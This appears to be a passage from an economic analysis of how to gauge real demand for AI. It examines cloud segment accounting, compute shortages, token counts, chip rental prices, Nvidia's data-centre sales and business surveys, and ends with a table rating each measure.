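In these figures, from Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, the costs outside the segments exceeded Google Cloud's profit in all three years. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet attributed these costs mainly to shared AI research and development. Charging half of the 2025 costs to Google Cloud would have cut its operating margin from 24% to about 9%, and charging all of them would have resulted in a loss of $2.9 billion.

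Charging the full amount to Google Cloud would be too much, because Google also uses the models in its search engine and free Gemini app. But for the boom to be real, customers or advertisers must eventually pay for developing the models, so Google Cloud's margin overstates what Alphabet earns from AI. The gap narrowed over these years, as the segment's profit rose by $12.2 billion and the other costs by $7.6 billion.

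When Amazon's shops use AWS's servers, they bear a share of the cost, but AWS records no revenue because Amazon's segments do not charge one another for services. AWS's revenue growth therefore comes from outside customers, though these include Anthropic and OpenAI, in which Amazon holds stakes.

### What a shortage does to growth rates

All three cloud companies said in October 2026 that they could not supply everything customers wanted. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and said that outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late, Chittum reported. Google gives its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, priority over cloud customers for computing capacity, which can limit Google Cloud's sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

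During a shortage, a cloud company sells all the computing it has, so its sales depend on how fast it can add capacity:

Sales = price × the smaller of capacity and demand

Suppose the price stays the same and the company increases its capacity by half each year.

| Units of computing | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100 | 150 | 225 |
| Demand at the current price | 180 | 190 | 195 |
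| Sales | 100 | 150 | 195 |
| Growth in sales | | 50% | 30% |
| Growth in demand | | 6% | 3% |

Sales grow quickly in both years, although demand hardly grows. In Year 3 the shortage ends and 30 units stand idle, yet sales still grow 30%. Sales growth can also understate demand growth. If demand had tripled in Year 2, sales would still have grown only 50%.

A shortage shows that demand exceeds sales, but sales growth is then a poor guide to how fast demand is growing. Amazon expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meeting that forecast depends on both customer demand and how quickly the company can open data centres.

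Customers may also exaggerate their needs when supply is short. A developer that needs 1,000 servers might ask each of three cloud companies for 1,000, expecting only one to deliver. Each company then counts the whole request as unmet demand. Signed contracts are more reliable evidence of demand because they are expensive to cancel.

A shortage can raise sales while reducing profit margins. Alphabet plans to rent more computing capacity from other companies in the fourth quarter to serve more customers, and expects this to put pressure on Google Cloud's margin, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account and transcript of the earnings call.

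### Tokens and users

Token counts measure use directly. At the end of 2025, customers were processing more than 10 billion tokens a minute through the programming interface (API) for Google's models. By October 2026 they were processing almost 32 billion a minute. That rate had risen 40% in a quarter and more than quadrupled in a year.

This count leaves out the free Gemini app, which makes it better evidence of paying demand than a total for all of Google's products. But it doesn't show how much the customers paid:

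Revenue from tokens = tokens customers pay for × average price per token

If tokens quadruple while the average price halves, revenue only doubles. Amazon's figures suggest that falling prices could be important. Token use on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models, grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending by Fortune 500 companies, the largest US companies by revenue, grew nearly sevenfold. If both figures covered the same customers, spending per token would have fallen by about 59%. But the token figure also includes Bedrock's many smaller customers, so the true change could be quite different.

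Token counts also depend on how efficiently the software works, so they can rise without customers getting more done. Many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and an agent may reread the same material at every step of a task. An agent that reads a 50,000-token file at each of 20 steps processes a million tokens to complete one job. A better model that needs only ten steps would produce the same result with half the tokens.

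According to Alphabet figures reported by Haranas, more than 2,600 customers each used at least 100 billion tokens over the past year, and about 75 used at least 10 trillion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, those thresholds would equal $100,000 and $10 million a year. Customers who used Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, in the third quarter of 2025 more than quadrupled their spending within a year. That increase is better evidence of demand than any token count because it measures money, but the product was young and the starting amount may have been small.

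User counts are weaker evidence than spending. The Gemini app has a billion users, but someone who asks it one free question counts as much as someone who pays for a subscription. Advertising can turn free use into revenue, but this may happen slowly, as it has with Google's search engine. The number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years in the third quarter, which Alphabet credited to AI. Yet growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

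Google earns most of this revenue when people click on advertisements. Paid clicks rose 8% and the average price per click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% increase. Clicks grew 11% over the first nine months as a whole, so their growth slowed while growth in searches sped up. Alphabet's managers attributed this to exchange rates and weaker advertising in some industries, but also acknowledged that searches in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, so far earn less than other searches. They compared this with the move to mobile phones, when Google also improved the product first and added advertising later. The comparison is reasonable, but until the advertising revenue arrives, the extra searches raise Google's costs and provide little evidence that anyone will pay for AI.

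### Rental prices for current chips

The price of renting a chip for an hour shows what customers will pay for computing today, whereas a backlog shows what they agreed to pay some time ago. A reader can compare this rent with the cost of supplying the chip:

Break-even rent = yearly cost ÷ hours rented out in a year

Suppose a chip and its share of the server and building cost $50,000 and last five years, and electricity and staff cost another $3,000 a year. The yearly cost is $13,000. If customers rent the chip 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year, the owner needs about $2.12 an hour to break even, before any return for investors. A rent of $3 an hour would be encouraging, but at $1.40 the owner would lose money even if the chip were rented all the time.

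Changes in the price of renting AI chips are hard to interpret without knowing the supply. Amazon cut the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips by up to 44% in June 2025, then raised the price of reserving blocks of the newer H200 by about 15% in January 2026. Prices can rise because there are more customers, but also because chips arrive late or electricity is short. They can fall because demand has weakened, or because many new chips have arrived, even if customers are using more computing than ever.

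Technical progress complicates comparisons of rental prices between chip generations. If a new chip does three times as much work as its predecessor and costs twice as much to rent, the rent per chip has doubled, but the price of the work, which is what customers care about, has fallen by a third.

Published rents also cover only part of the market. Large developers usually sign private contracts for several years, while the advertised price applies to customers who need capacity soon. A single developer that needs capacity quickly can push up that price, as Anthropic probably helped to do when it rented expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. High rents, like the shortage itself, are weaker evidence of demand if customers are paying with investors' money.

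### Why chip sales measure the builders' spending

Nvidia's data-centre sales, the figure people often cite first as proof of the boom, were $51.2 billion of its $57.0 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2025. Its operating income has more than doubled since. These sales are real, and customers pay for most of the chips soon after delivery. But the customers are server makers, cloud companies and AI developers, who buy chips because they expect other people to pay for AI later.

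Chip sales can grow for several years even if final demand is too low to justify them. A cloud company that buys $10 billion of Nvidia chips in 2026 might need more than $20 billion from its own customers by 2031 to cover the chips, buildings, electricity and a return for investors. Nvidia records its $10 billion in 2026 whether or not those customers spend that much.

Some chips may not be in use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them. Buyers may also order early because they fear a shortage or new export controls. Such stockpiling raises sales now and lowers them later, without changing how much AI people use.

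Chip sales also exaggerate changes in demand, because they depend on how much capacity builders want to add. Suppose a cloud company needs 100 servers in the first year, then 150, 200 and 225. Ignoring replacements, it buys 50 servers in each of the second and third years and 25 in the fourth. Its purchases halve that year, even though its customers use 12.5% more computing. A fall in Nvidia's sales would therefore not by itself show that demand for AI had fallen.

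### Surveys of businesses

Surveys can measure AI use by final customers without relying on the sellers' accounts. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The results measure the share of firms using AI, but not how much they use or pay for, so a shop whose owner writes advertisements with a free chatbot counts the same as a bank that spends $50 million a year on AI.

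The wording of a survey question can greatly change the measured rate of AI adoption. The US Census Bureau originally asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes in the autumn of 2025. It then asked about use in any business function, which includes tasks such as marketing and bookkeeping, and the share rose to about 17%. Joining the two series would show a jump in adoption that came mostly from the new question.

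The adoption rate can also stay flat while spending grows. Anthropic's existing customers seem to account for most of its recent growth. They would have answered yes to the Bureau's question in both years, so even a ninefold increase in their spending would not change the rate.

Whether AI affects customers' profits bears on whether they will keep paying for it. In a 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 managers and employees around the world by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% said their organisation used AI regularly in at least one function, but only 39% reported any effect on its operating profit. Most of those put the effect at less than 5% of operating profit.

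The gap between the two percentages should concern sellers, because companies that see no benefit may eventually cut their spending. However, these answers are estimates by people who may not know, and may not want to admit, what a project achieved. A manager can credit AI with savings that came from ordinary job cuts. The answers can also understate AI's value. If every insurer uses AI to handle claims more cheaply and competition forces them all to lower their premiums, they may all report no increase in profit. AI would still be worth paying for, because any insurer that gave it up would have higher costs than its rivals.

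### Rating the measures

The table rates each measure on four criteria. "Close to final customer" means the figure reflects the people and businesses who use AI, not the companies that supply it. "Independent of sellers' money" means suppliers can't easily raise the figure by investing in their customers. "Free of estimates" means the figure rests on counts and payments instead of judgements. "Fast" means a change in demand would soon affect the figure. The ratings are judgements about how the measures worked in 2026.

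| Measure | Close to final customer | Independent of sellers' money | Free of estimates | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's operating income | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Free cash flow | Low | Medium | High | Low |
| AI developers' run rate | High | High | Medium | High |
| Cloud companies' backlog | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Cloud segment revenue | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
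| Cloud segment operating income | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Tokens processed for customers | High | Medium | High | High |
| Rental prices for current chips | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Business adoption, Census Bureau | High | High | Medium | High |
| Reported profit effects, McKinsey | High | High | Low | Low |

Token counts and business adoption are among the best-rated indicators, but neither measures spending. A supplier could raise both by giving its models away. They are most useful alongside revenue from the same customers, because free offers or falling prices are a much less likely explanation when use and spending rise together.

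How quickly a measure reacts matters most if demand begins to weaken. During a shortage, cloud revenue would probably hold up for a while because waiting customers would take any capacity that others gave up. Waiting lists, which outsiders can't see, would shrink first, and then short-term rental prices would fall. Revenue would fall only once some servers stood idle or customers renewed contracts at lower prices.
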